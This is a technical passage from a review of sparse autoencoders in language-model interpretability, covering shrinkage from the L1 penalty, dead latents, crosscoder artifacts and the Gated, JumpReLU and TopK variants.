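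*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, a linear encoder followed by a ReLU cannot recover every code with one or two non-zeros. When only one of two atoms is present, it can push the other's pre-activation below zero, since the ReLU still outputs zero. When both are present, both pre-activations must be exactly right, so neither atom can affect the other's. If this held for every pair, the n atoms would produce n independent patterns of pre-activations. But the encoder computes all pre-activations from the m entries of the activation vector, which allows at most m independent patterns, and m is smaller than n.

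O'Neill and colleagues stress that this is a worst case. A one-layer encoder can be nearly right on most codes in practice, and the proof does not apply to encoders with several layers. Their experiments used 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active atoms per input, and the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Solving for each code separately gave a correlation with the true codes more than 10% higher than the SAE's.

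On activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, adding a hidden layer to an SAE's encoder reduced the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055 and L0 from 35.7 to 31.1. It also increased the share of dead latents from 11% to 22%.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested SAEs on new combinations of features from training. When they replaced the encoder with FISTA but kept the SAE's dictionary, the codes were still poor. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, many of whose atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. The encoder may still be partly responsible, since training adjusts the atoms using the codes it produces.

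A lower reconstruction error also does not guarantee more useful latents. On synthetic data, the five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. On Pythia-160M, the improvement was much smaller, and simple classifiers that used a few latents to detect known concepts were about as accurate as before (0.908 versus 0.907). *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that extra ISTA steps in other recent work also improved reconstruction but barely changed such scores.

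### The scale loophole

An SAE can lower its penalty without making its codes sparser. Halving a latent's encoder vector and bias halves its activation on every input. Doubling its atom then restores the original reconstruction, while the latent's penalty stays halved. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. In the numerical example, making the activations a tenth as large and the atoms ten times as long would reduce the penalty from 1.1 to 0.11, with the same two latents active.

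Bricken and colleagues keep every atom at length 1, so the autoencoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening atoms to compensate. At first they rescaled the atoms after each training step. This undid part of each update, but Adam, the training algorithm, still used the full gradients to compute later steps. Removing the part of the gradient that points along the atom before each step lowered the loss slightly. Cunningham and colleagues also normalise their atoms, although with tied weights longer atoms would not exactly compensate for smaller activations, because lengthening an atom also lengthens its encoder vector.

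The other fix, which Anthropic adopted in 2024, multiplies each activation by the length of its atom:

λ Σ zⱼ‖dⱼ‖₂.

Halving the activation and doubling the atom leaves this product unchanged, so the atoms can have any length. Dividing each atom by its length after training, and multiplying its encoder vector and bias by the same number, gives an SAE with unit atoms and the same reconstructions and loss. Both fixes therefore have the same best possible loss, but training can follow different paths towards it. Anthropic considered this the most important change to its training method since 2023.

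The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the data. Doubling all activation vectors multiplies the squared error by four but the L1 norm only by two, so the same λ has less effect. Anthropic therefore rescales the activation vectors to an average length of √m, which makes values of λ more comparable between models.

### Dead latents

The flat part of the ReLU makes zeros stable, but it can also keep a latent inactive on every input. If the pre-activation is always negative, no gradient reaches the encoder vector or the bias, and the atom receives none because its gradient is proportional to the activation. The latent's own weights then stop changing, and it stays dead unless a shift in the shared offset makes its pre-activation positive on some input. The exact lasso avoids this problem because it solves a new optimization for each input and uses an atom whenever the KKT conditions require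 it.

In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan suggest that the L1 penalty often kills latents before they find a useful atom. If a latent's atom doesn't help the reconstruction, the penalty pushes the latent down whenever it activates. Their evidence came from a large group of nearly dead latents in one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs. These latents activated on only about one input in ten million, compared with about one in 100,000 for more typical latents. Their encoder vectors put almost all their weight on neurons that were weakly active on every input. Since these neurons were nearly constant, the weights worked like an extra negative bias.

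Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them at four points during training:

1. Find the latents that have not activated in the past 12,500 training steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Point the latent's atom and encoder vector in the direction of that input. Make the encoder vector a fifth as long as the average for live latents, and set the bias to zero.
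5. Reset Adam's running averages for the changed weights.

The new latent responds to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and its short encoder vector keeps it from disturbing other latents at first. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. By April 2024, Anthropic no longer needed resampling because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Its new method raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which may give latents time to find useful atoms. But the method included several other changes, and Anthropic did not test every one separately.

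Many SAEs now use an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that at three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, 61% to 83% of a standard SAE's latents were dead without this loss and almost none were dead with it. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a drop from 2,713 to 38 dead latents out of 9,216 with the loss. That SAE had a fixed limit of 64 active latents per input, so such a limit can leave latents dead too.

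The auxiliary loss can fail for the same reason that latents die. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that if this loss also uses a ReLU, latents with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. To fix this, the paper uses a leaky ReLU in the auxiliary loss only, so that a small fraction of each negative value gets through. Even with an auxiliary loss, the SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) had more dead latents when only 15 latents were active per input on average. Many of the dead latents still activated, but too rarely to count as alive.

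### Which properties of the lasso carry over

These properties carry over exactly:

- Coefficients can be exactly zero.
- The penalty has the same slope for every active coefficient, whatever its size.
- With orthogonal atoms of length 1, an encoder can compute the exact non-negative lasso code.

These carry over approximately:

- An active atom's correlation with the residual equals λ, but only on average over inputs.
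- A threshold decides which coefficients are non-zero, but training sets it separately for each latent.
- The penalty shrinks the surviving coefficients, by an amount that also depends on the encoder.

These do not carry over:

- The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one.
- The code for one input does not depend on the other inputs.
- An atom with a zero coefficient has a correlation of at most λ with the residual.
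- With atoms in general position, a code has no more non-zeros than the data have dimensions.
- The conditions under which L1 minimisation finds the right support guarantee that the computed code has it.

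## Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders: derivation and measurements

With orthogonal atoms, the lasso shrinks every surviving coefficient toward zero by λ. SAE researchers call the same effect feature suppression. Its size is harder to predict in an SAE, because the encoder computes all codes from shared weights and nobody knows the true strengths of a language model's features. For a single feature, we can still derive the shrinkage exactly.

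### A single feature

Suppose the activation vectors have d dimensions and contain one feature, which is either absent or present with strength g. An SAE with a single latent learns the feature's direction as its atom, with length 1, and gives the activation a whenever the feature is present. Many SAEs average the squared error over the d dimensions and add c times the L1 norm of the code. On an input with the feature, the loss is then

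(g − a)²/d + ca.

Its derivative, −2(g − a)/d + c, equals zero at

a = g − cd/2.

This is soft thresholding again. Multiplying the loss by d/2 gives ½(g − a)² + (cd/2)a, so λ = cd/2 in the convention that puts ½ on the squared error. If g is below cd/2, the best activation is zero and the SAE does not represent the feature. The feature's frequency does not affect the best activation, because if the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, p multiplies both the error and the penalty.

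When d = 512, a penalty of c = 0.002 lowers every activation by 0.512 and removes features weaker than that. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the same c would subtract 4.1.

### Reconstructions of Pythia-70M

In early 2024, two researchers trained SAEs with these values of c and d on Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They trained one SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each layer. The average number of latents active per input ranged from 13 to 81 across the SAEs. To look for shrinkage, they divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation vector. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and almost 1 in the last.

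They then tried to repair the trained SAEs. They inserted a scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, and continued training without the sparsity penalty. This can easily ruin the codes, since the encoder no longer has any reason to keep them sparse. All three variants that adjusted part of the encoder, even if only its biases, made many more latents active. The variants with a frozen encoder left the same latents active as before and reduced the error:

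| What the extra training could change | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors, decoder offset and atoms | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Control: original SAE and loss | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The perplexity gap is how much it rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the layer's real activations. In the first layer, the third variant lowered perplexity from 93.8 to 78.8. The control shows that longer training alone would have made almost no difference.

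Even the best variant left about three quarters of the perplexity gap in place. Some of the rest may still be due to shrinkage, because a scaling factor can't fully undo a subtraction. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on some inputs and 3 on equally many others, and the penalty reduces these to 0.5 and 2.5. The factor with the lowest squared error is 1.23, which gives 0.62 and 3.08. The weak activations are still much too low, and the strong ones are now slightly too high. Missing features and badly chosen atoms also contribute to the gap, and rescaling can't fix either.

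### Frequent latents lose more

The single-feature case implies that these corrections should add about the same amount to every latent, regardless of how often it activates. Weak latents should therefore need the largest scaling factors.

The researchers checked both predictions in the fifth layer, using the variant that also trained the atoms. The first prediction was fairly accurate. The logarithm of a latent's average strength correlated at −0.71 with its scaling factor, but only −0.08 with the amount added back. The second was wrong. The logarithm of a latent's frequency correlated at 0.79 with the scaling factor and 0.57 with the amount added. Controlling for strength left both correlations at about 0.65. The latents with the largest relative losses were therefore weak ones that activated often.

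This remains unexplained. A possible cause is overlap between atoms, which the single-feature case leaves out. In the lasso, a coefficient's shrinkage depends on which other atoms are active and how much they overlap with its own atom, and frequent latents may differ from rare ones in both.

The researchers also considered regression dilution, which lowers activations even without any penalty. In ordinary regression, noise in an input makes the fitted coefficient too small. An SAE latent is a noisy input because other features can accidentally activate it. Suppose a latent always activates with the same strength, but a fifth of its activations are accidental. If the feature's true strength is 1, the contribution that minimises the squared error is 0.8, since the feature is present in only 80% of those activations. The effect should be largest for rare features, because accidental activations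 make up a larger share of their latents' activations.

However, regression dilution doesn't explain the correlation with frequency. The dilution comes from the encoder, which stayed frozen. In the example, 0.8 is already the best value for reconstruction, so training the decoder further wouldn't change it.

### The relative reconstruction bias

The ratio of lengths is an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because a reconstruction can be too short for other reasons. Suppose the activation vector is (2, 1) and the SAE has only the atom (1, 0). Even without a penalty, its best reconstruction is (2, 0), which is 0.89 times as long as the original. The atom's activation of 2 is correct, and the reconstruction is too short because the SAE has no atom for the second coordinate.

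Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use a measure that avoids this problem. They ask by what single number γ one should divide all reconstructions to make the average squared error as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = E‖x̂‖₂² / E⟨x̂, x⟩,

where E is the average over inputs. If γ is 1, no overall rescaling would help. If γ is below 1, the reconstructions are too short. In the example, the reconstruction (2, 0) has γ = 4/4 = 1. If a penalty shortens it to (1.5, 0), γ is 2.25/3 = 0.75, which is exactly the fraction of the activation that survives. The ratio of lengths would be 0.67.

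The same formula shows why an SAE with γ = 1 still produces short reconstructions unless it is perfect. When γ is 1, E‖x̂‖₂² equals E⟨x̂, x⟩, so the reconstruction and the residual x − x̂ are orthogonal on average. By Pythagoras,

E‖x̂‖₂² = E‖x‖₂² − E‖x − x̂‖₂².

If the squared error is 20% of the squared length of the activations, an unbiased SAE keeps 80% of the squared length, or about 89% of the length. A ratio of 0.89, as in the first layer of Pythia-70M, therefore doesn't prove shrinkage by itself. The extra training is better evidence, because it lengthened the reconstructions by 7% to 10% in the first five layers. Most of the length still missing afterwards is what one would expect from an imperfect SAE.

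*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures shrinkage by the ratio of the reconstructed to the original L1 magnitude. This ratio has the same weakness as the ratio of lengths. If the original is (2, 1) and the reconstruction is (2, 0), it is 0.67 even though the activation is correct.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed γ for SAEs on several language models. Shrinkage generally became worse as they raised the L1 coefficient. These are some of their results for the attention output in layer 20 of Gemma-7B:

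| L1 coefficient | Average active latents (L0) | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 0.895 |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 0.878 |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 0.841 |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 0.786 |
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 0.715 |

At the same site, their Gated SAE, which penalises only the decision to activate a latent, had values of γ between 0.99 and 1.04.

A γ near 1 is weak evidence that the activations are accurate, because γ is computed from whole reconstructions, not individual latents. The penalty doesn't apply to the SAE's offset. If an offset of length 10 accounts for most of an activation vector, and the penalty halves an orthogonal feature of strength 1, γ is still 0.998. Errors can also push γ above 1. One L1-trained SAE on the residual stream of Gemma-7B, with more than 90% of its latents dead, had a γ of 2.18, which means its reconstructions were far too long.

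Correcting the activations also undoes only part of the harm the penalty does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the weights of L1-trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of Gated SAEs' advantage. The rest must come from better encoder directions or better atoms, since the corrected SAEs kept the old ones. So the L1 penalty appears to harm the directions an SAE learns as well as the activations it assigns to them.

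### Re-optimising the activations

A more direct test of shrinkage is to look for better activations and see whether they are larger. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this in three steps:

1. Run the encoder on an input and record which latents are active.
2. Freeze this support and all the atoms.
3. Adjust only the active latents' values, without letting any become negative, until the squared error is as small as possible.

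This is the SAE version of refitting a lasso solution by least squares. If a penalty shrinks activations, refitting should mostly raise them, whereas random encoder errors should lead to increases about as often as decreases. Gao and colleagues found that refitting raised activations on average in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

The average adjustment can understate shrinkage, though, because it also includes corrections to latents that the encoder should not have activated. In the earlier numerical example, the encoder returned the activations 1.5 and 0.7 for an input equal to twice the first atom. The best values on this support are 2 and 0. The first activation rises by 0.5, which is the shrinkage, but the second falls by 0.7 because its latent should have been inactive. The sum of the activations therefore falls, even though the penalty shrank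 the first one.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test in a setting with known features. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network represented the 22 most important features in superposition and did not represent the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 atoms on the network's activations, using three random seeds for each setting. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with its direction, ignoring the sign.

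| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

TopK had a lower reconstruction error at every comparable level of sparsity, often by a factor of five or more. It was clearly better at finding the features only in the sparsest pair, where it recovered all 22 with every seed. At an L0 of 9 or more, both methods missed most of them. On average only about one feature is present at a time, so an SAE with 9 active latents can easily rebuild the input from the wrong atoms. The SAEs of each type with the highest error recovered the most features, so reconstruction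 error alone would be a poor guide to feature recovery here.

For the refinement test, Bal used the sparsest SAE of each type and 5,000 new activation vectors. Refinement raised the L1 SAE's activations by 22.5% on average and cut its squared error by 91.2%. It changed the TopK SAE's activations by only −0.05% on average but still cut its error by 64.8%. The TopK encoder's values were evidently inaccurate too, but they were too high about as much as too low. The evidence for shrinkage is therefore the rise in the L1 SAE's activations, since a large drop in error also occurs without a penalty.

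The two studies differ on how much of the L1 penalty's disadvantage comes from shrinkage. Applying Bal's percentages to the errors in the table would give the L1 SAE an error of about 0.0013 and the TopK SAE 0.0037, so in the toy model, better activations would make the L1 SAE reconstruct more accurately than the TopK SAE. In the language models of Gao and colleagues, refinement closed only part of the gap between the two types of SAE. This result agrees with the experiment of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and it is the better guide to practice because the toy model, with 8 dimensions and independent features, is an easy case.

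### Which uses suffer

Shrinkage does the most obvious harm when researchers put an SAE's reconstructions back into the language model, for example to test whether the SAE has captured what the model uses. Later layers then receive activation vectors that are too short, with some features shrunk proportionally more than others. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this can lower "loss recovered" scores, which measure how much of the model's predictive performance survives the replacement. An experimenter might then blame missing features for damage caused by wrong magnitudes. Gao and colleagues found that refining the activations improved the language model's predictions as well as the squared error.

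Shrinkage also makes comparisons between features unreliable. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) divides each latent's average activation by the total over all latents, and interprets the result as the share of a network's limited capacity that the feature receives. Suppose two features occur equally often, with strengths 3 and 1. Their true shares are 75% and 25%. After a loss of 0.5 each, the shares become 83% and 17%, and with λ = 1 the weaker feature's share is zero. This is consistent with the paper's definition, which makes the shares relative to the SAE's own penalty, but it means that they partly depend on the choice of λ.

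Whether shrinkage makes a threshold less reliable depends on how the threshold was chosen. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm when a latent's activation exceeds 2. If its designers chose that number for one SAE and then switch to another with a larger λ, the system will miss cases it used to catch. They can avoid this by choosing a new threshold from the second SAE's activations, as long as shrinkage lowers those activations by a constant amount and the feature is strong enough to activate the latent.

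Bal also lists comparisons of one feature's strength across inputs among the affected uses. In the single-feature case, shrinkage changes the ratios between those strengths but not their order. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, and shrinkage by a constant amount leaves that list unchanged. It also doesn't change where the atoms point or which latents are active, except that weak activations disappear. The damage to learned directions that Rajamanoharan and colleagues inferred is a separate problem that can also affect these uses.

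Many researchers now avoid shrinkage by choosing a different SAE design. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, gives this as its reason for using TopK SAEs.

### When a shared feature looks new

Shrinkage can also mislead researchers about whether a feature exists. The clearest example comes from crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. Researchers use them to find out what changes when additional training, called fine-tuning, turns a base language model into a chatbot. A crosscoder computes one code from the activations of both models, but each latent has two atoms, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If a latent's base atom has length zero, the latent does not help rebuild the base model's activations. Earlier work interpreted such "chat-only" latents as concepts that the model had learned during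 fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the L1 penalty can produce these zeros by itself. The crosscoder's penalty is

λ Σ zⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖₂ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖₂).

Consider a concept that has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model whenever it occurs. Let v be the latent's contribution to the chat model's reconstruction, its activation times the length of its chat atom, and let u be its contribution to the base model's. With half the squared error for each model and λ = 0.5, the loss is

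½(3 − v)² + ½(0.4 − u)² + 0.5(u + v).

The problem splits into two parts, and soft thresholding solves each, giving v = 2.5 and u = 0. The base model represents the concept, but the crosscoder gives it a base atom of length zero. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

The crosscoder penalises u + v, the L1 norm of the pair (u, v), whose ball is a diamond with corners where u or v is zero. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would have one long atom per latent and would penalise its total length, √(u² + v²). This is the L2 norm of the pair, whose ball is a disc. With the same λ, the solution would be u = 0.33 and v = 2.50, both nonzero. Minder and colleagues attribute the crosscoder's tendency towards one-sided latents to this difference between the penalties.

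They describe a second problem, Latent Decoupling, which involves no shrinkage. Suppose a concept occurs equally in both models. It can be represented by one shared latent or by two latents, one with only a chat atom and the other with only a base atom. Both solutions have the same reconstructions and the same L1 penalty, but the second has twice as many active latents, so its L0 penalty would be higher. Splitting can even be an advantage when the two models use the concept on partly different inputs. An accurate description then needs three latents: one for inputs on which both models use the concept, one for inputs on which only the chat model does, and one for inputs on which only the base model does. Two single-model latents achieve the same loss and leave a latent free to represent something else.

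To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues use a test they call Latent Scaling. They take the product of a chat-only latent's activations and its chat atom, and compute the factor β that scales it to best fit the base model's activations. They then do the same for the chat model. The ratio of the base factor to the chat factor should be near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model, and near 1 if both models represent it equally. To distinguish the two problems, they apply the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error. Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's error, whereas in Latent Decoupling other latents have already added it to the base model's reconstruction.

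They compared L1 crosscoders with BatchTopK crosscoders, which have no L1 penalty and keep only the largest activations in each batch of inputs. The table shows how many latents appeared to exist only in the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were false by Latent Scaling, with a ratio above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparent | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparent | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
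| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Someone who trusted the L1 crosscoder for the reasoning model would have reported 59 new concepts, nearly all of which the original model already had.

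Minder and colleagues also tested how the latents affect predictions in Gemma 2 2B. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. With all latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the difference over the first nine tokens measured, so the L1 crosscoder had captured as much of the chat model's behaviour as the BatchTopK crosscoder. But atom length didn't show which of the L1 crosscoder's latents mattered. The half of its selected latents that looked most chat-specific by atom length did no better than the other half, whereas in the BatchTopK crosscoder the most specific half closed 50% of the difference and the other half 6%. Ranking the L1 crosscoder's latents by Latent Scaling did identify the important ones.

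BatchTopK has its own bias, in favor of shared latents, which makes its low rate of false findings a little less impressive. It selects latents by their total contribution to both models, so a shared latent that contributes 0.6 to each is selected ahead of a latent that contributes 1 to the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried a version that selects latents for each model separately. This version found more chat-only latents, but Latent Decoupling increased, and the number of latents that passed their tests did not increase.

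## Methods that confine or replace the L1 penalty

The constant slope of an L1 penalty turns latents off and also lowers the activations of those that stay on. Since 2024, researchers have tried to keep the first effect without the second by applying the penalty only to the decision of whether a latent is active, fixing the number of active latents, or using a penalty whose slope falls as activations grow. Statisticians had already tried similar remedies for the lasso, such as refitting, best-subset selection, SCAD and MCP.

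Zhu and colleagues derive several of the resulting encoders by taking one step of an ISTA-like algorithm from the all-zero code. With an L1 penalty, this step soft-thresholds the pre-activations. If the penalty is instead λ for each active latent, the step leaves every pre-activation above √(2λ) unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If at most k latents may be active, it keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Most of the replacements are therefore forms of hard thresholding.

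On a graph of activation against pre-activation, soft thresholding gives a line that is flat at zero up to the threshold λ and then climbs at 45 degrees, λ below the diagonal. Hard thresholding gives a line that is also flat at zero up to the threshold, but then jumps to the diagonal and follows it.

### Gated SAEs

In an ordinary SAE, the same pre-activation determines whether a latent is active and how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates why this is a problem. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 2 when its feature is present, but cross-talk can raise it to 0.5 when the feature is absent. With a plain ReLU, the latent often activates by mistake. Lowering the bias by 0.5 prevents this but also reduces the correct activation to 1.5. Lengthening the encoder vector could scale the activation back to 2, but if the feature's strength varies, no single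 scaling factor corrects every value.

The Gated SAE, from an earlier paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, computes two numbers for each latent:

πⱼ = ⟨wⱼ, x − x₀⟩ + bⱼ

mⱼ = max(sⱼ⟨wⱼ, x − x₀⟩ + cⱼ, 0).

The latent's activation zⱼ is the magnitude mⱼ if the gate value πⱼ is positive, and zero otherwise. The gate value and the magnitude use the same encoder vector wⱼ, so the design adds only two parameters per latent, the scale sⱼ and a second bias. In a trained Gated SAE, the gate opens exactly when sⱼ⟨wⱼ, x − x₀⟩ + cⱼ exceeds the threshold cⱼ − sⱼbⱼ. If this threshold is positive, the latent hard-thresholds its input.

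Training is harder than with a ReLU, because the gate is either open or closed and so has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The loss therefore has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ Σ max(πⱼ, 0) + ‖x − x̂′‖₂².

- The first is the usual reconstruction error, computed from the activations zⱼ.
- The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, which pushes gates shut.
- The third is the error of another reconstruction, x̂′, which uses the positive gate values as the code. It pushes gates open when their atoms would help the reconstruction.

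The L1 penalty still shrinks the gate values, but they don't enter the final reconstruction. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken values don't train the atoms either.

The decoder runs twice, so each training step needs 50% more computation. Total training time usually grows by less, because much of that time is spent computing the language model's activations. To make the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAEs still typically needed about half as many active latents as the L1 SAEs for a similar reconstruction, and their γ was close to 1.

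### Is shrinkage the whole problem?

A Gated SAE could outperform an L1 SAE because its activations are larger, or because it learns better encoder vectors and atoms. Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the shrinkage from a frozen L1 SAE in their rescale-and-shift test, but this closed only a small part of the performance gap. The corrected SAE had the same structure as a Gated SAE of equal size, so the L1 penalty probably also harms the directions an SAE learns.

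Another of their experiments supports this. Performance fell when they unfroze the decoder in the third term of the loss, which let the shrunken gate values train the atoms as well. The repairs to the Pythia-70M SAEs also support this, since they worked better when the atoms could change too.

But the test also freezes the decision about which latents are active. L1 SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these latents might close some of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and imposing a threshold afterwards is sometimes better than training with a stronger penalty. Some of the apparent harm to directions may therefore come from the lack of a separate threshold. The test used only a one-layer language model, so the size of the effect in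 larger models is uncertain.

### JumpReLU SAEs

If a trained Gated SAE is a hard threshold, one could also train the threshold directly. JumpReLU SAEs do this. Each latent has its own threshold θⱼ. A pre-activation above θⱼ passes through unchanged, and any other becomes zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues train these SAEs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. Each active latent costs λ whether its activation is 1 or 100, so the penalty gives no reason to shrink it.

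The difficulty is again the gradient. For a single input, moving the threshold slightly almost never changes which latents are active, so the loss has a slope of zero with respect to θⱼ. But the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly. Raising θⱼ a little switches the latent off on the inputs whose pre-activations were just above it. On each of them the penalty falls by λ, while the squared error changes by some amount Δ. The slope of the average loss is therefore

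(E[Δ] − λ) × p(θⱼ),

where E[Δ] is the average of Δ over inputs at the threshold and p(θⱼ) is the density of pre-activations there. If switching the latent off costs less than λ in extra error on average, training should raise the threshold. With orthogonal atoms and accurate activations, switching off an activation of θⱼ adds θⱼ² to the squared error, so the best threshold is √λ. Adding the factor of one half to the error turns this into √(2λ), as in the derivation by Zhu and colleagues.

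A training batch contains almost no inputs exactly at the threshold, so the method averages over those in a narrow window around it. The forward pass computes the jump as usual, but the backward pass treats it as having a finite slope within the window, a technique called a straight-through estimator. A window that is too narrow contains few inputs and gives noisy estimates, while one that is too wide includes inputs for which the threshold hardly matters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked well for activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

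The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and the reconstruction error alone trains the encoder vectors, biases and atoms. This method therefore confines the sparsity penalty more strictly than a Gated SAE does. It also takes less compute to train, because the decoder runs only once.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of the language model Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed the activations more accurately than Gated SAEs. They were at least as accurate as TopK SAEs, and often slightly more accurate.

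### Keeping the largest activations

TopK removes the penalty. Keeping only the k largest pre-activations makes the code sparse, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. The user chooses k directly instead of trying different values of λ until L0 reaches the desired value. Gao and colleagues adopted this design from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) and used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

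TopK acts like JumpReLU with a threshold that varies by input and lies between the k-th and the next largest pre-activation. If the atoms are orthogonal with length 1 and the encoder vectors match them, TopK gives the best possible non-negative code with at most k active latents.

TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, however much or little there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in the batch. Suppose k is 2 and two inputs have these pre-activations:

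| Input | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2.5, 2 | 3, 2.5 | 3, 2.5, 2 |
| B | 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0.2 | 1 |

TopK drops a strong activation on input A and keeps a weak one on input B. BatchTopK gives A three latents and B one. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes this difference using Lagrange multipliers, which act as penalties for activating a latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

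During training, the code for one input depends on the other inputs in its batch. This would be awkward when the SAE is used later, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as the threshold. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold for all latents.

In tests of BatchTopK, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per input. The start-of-text marker, whose activations contain little information, needed very few. At equal average sparsity, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also performed better than JumpReLU at every level of sparsity on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, it always had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it preserved the language model's predictions better only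 at k = 16, not at 32 or 64.

AbsTopK, the signed version of TopK, keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values. From (−3, 2, 1) with k = 1, it keeps −3, whereas TopK keeps 2. Its graph is flat around zero and jumps to the diagonal on both sides. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts have opposite ends, such as male and female, and that an SAE without negative activations has to split each of these concepts between two latents. In one of their examples, a single latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

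AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity Zhu and colleagues tested. It also did slightly better when they used latents to make the language model Qwen3-4B refuse harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, steering at layer 18 raised the model's score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. But they varied the sparsity of the JumpReLU SAEs by adjusting the thresholds by hand, so the comparison doesn't test JumpReLU at its best. Signed latents could also create a new problem, because one latent could represent two unrelated features that point in opposite directions, as features may in superposition.

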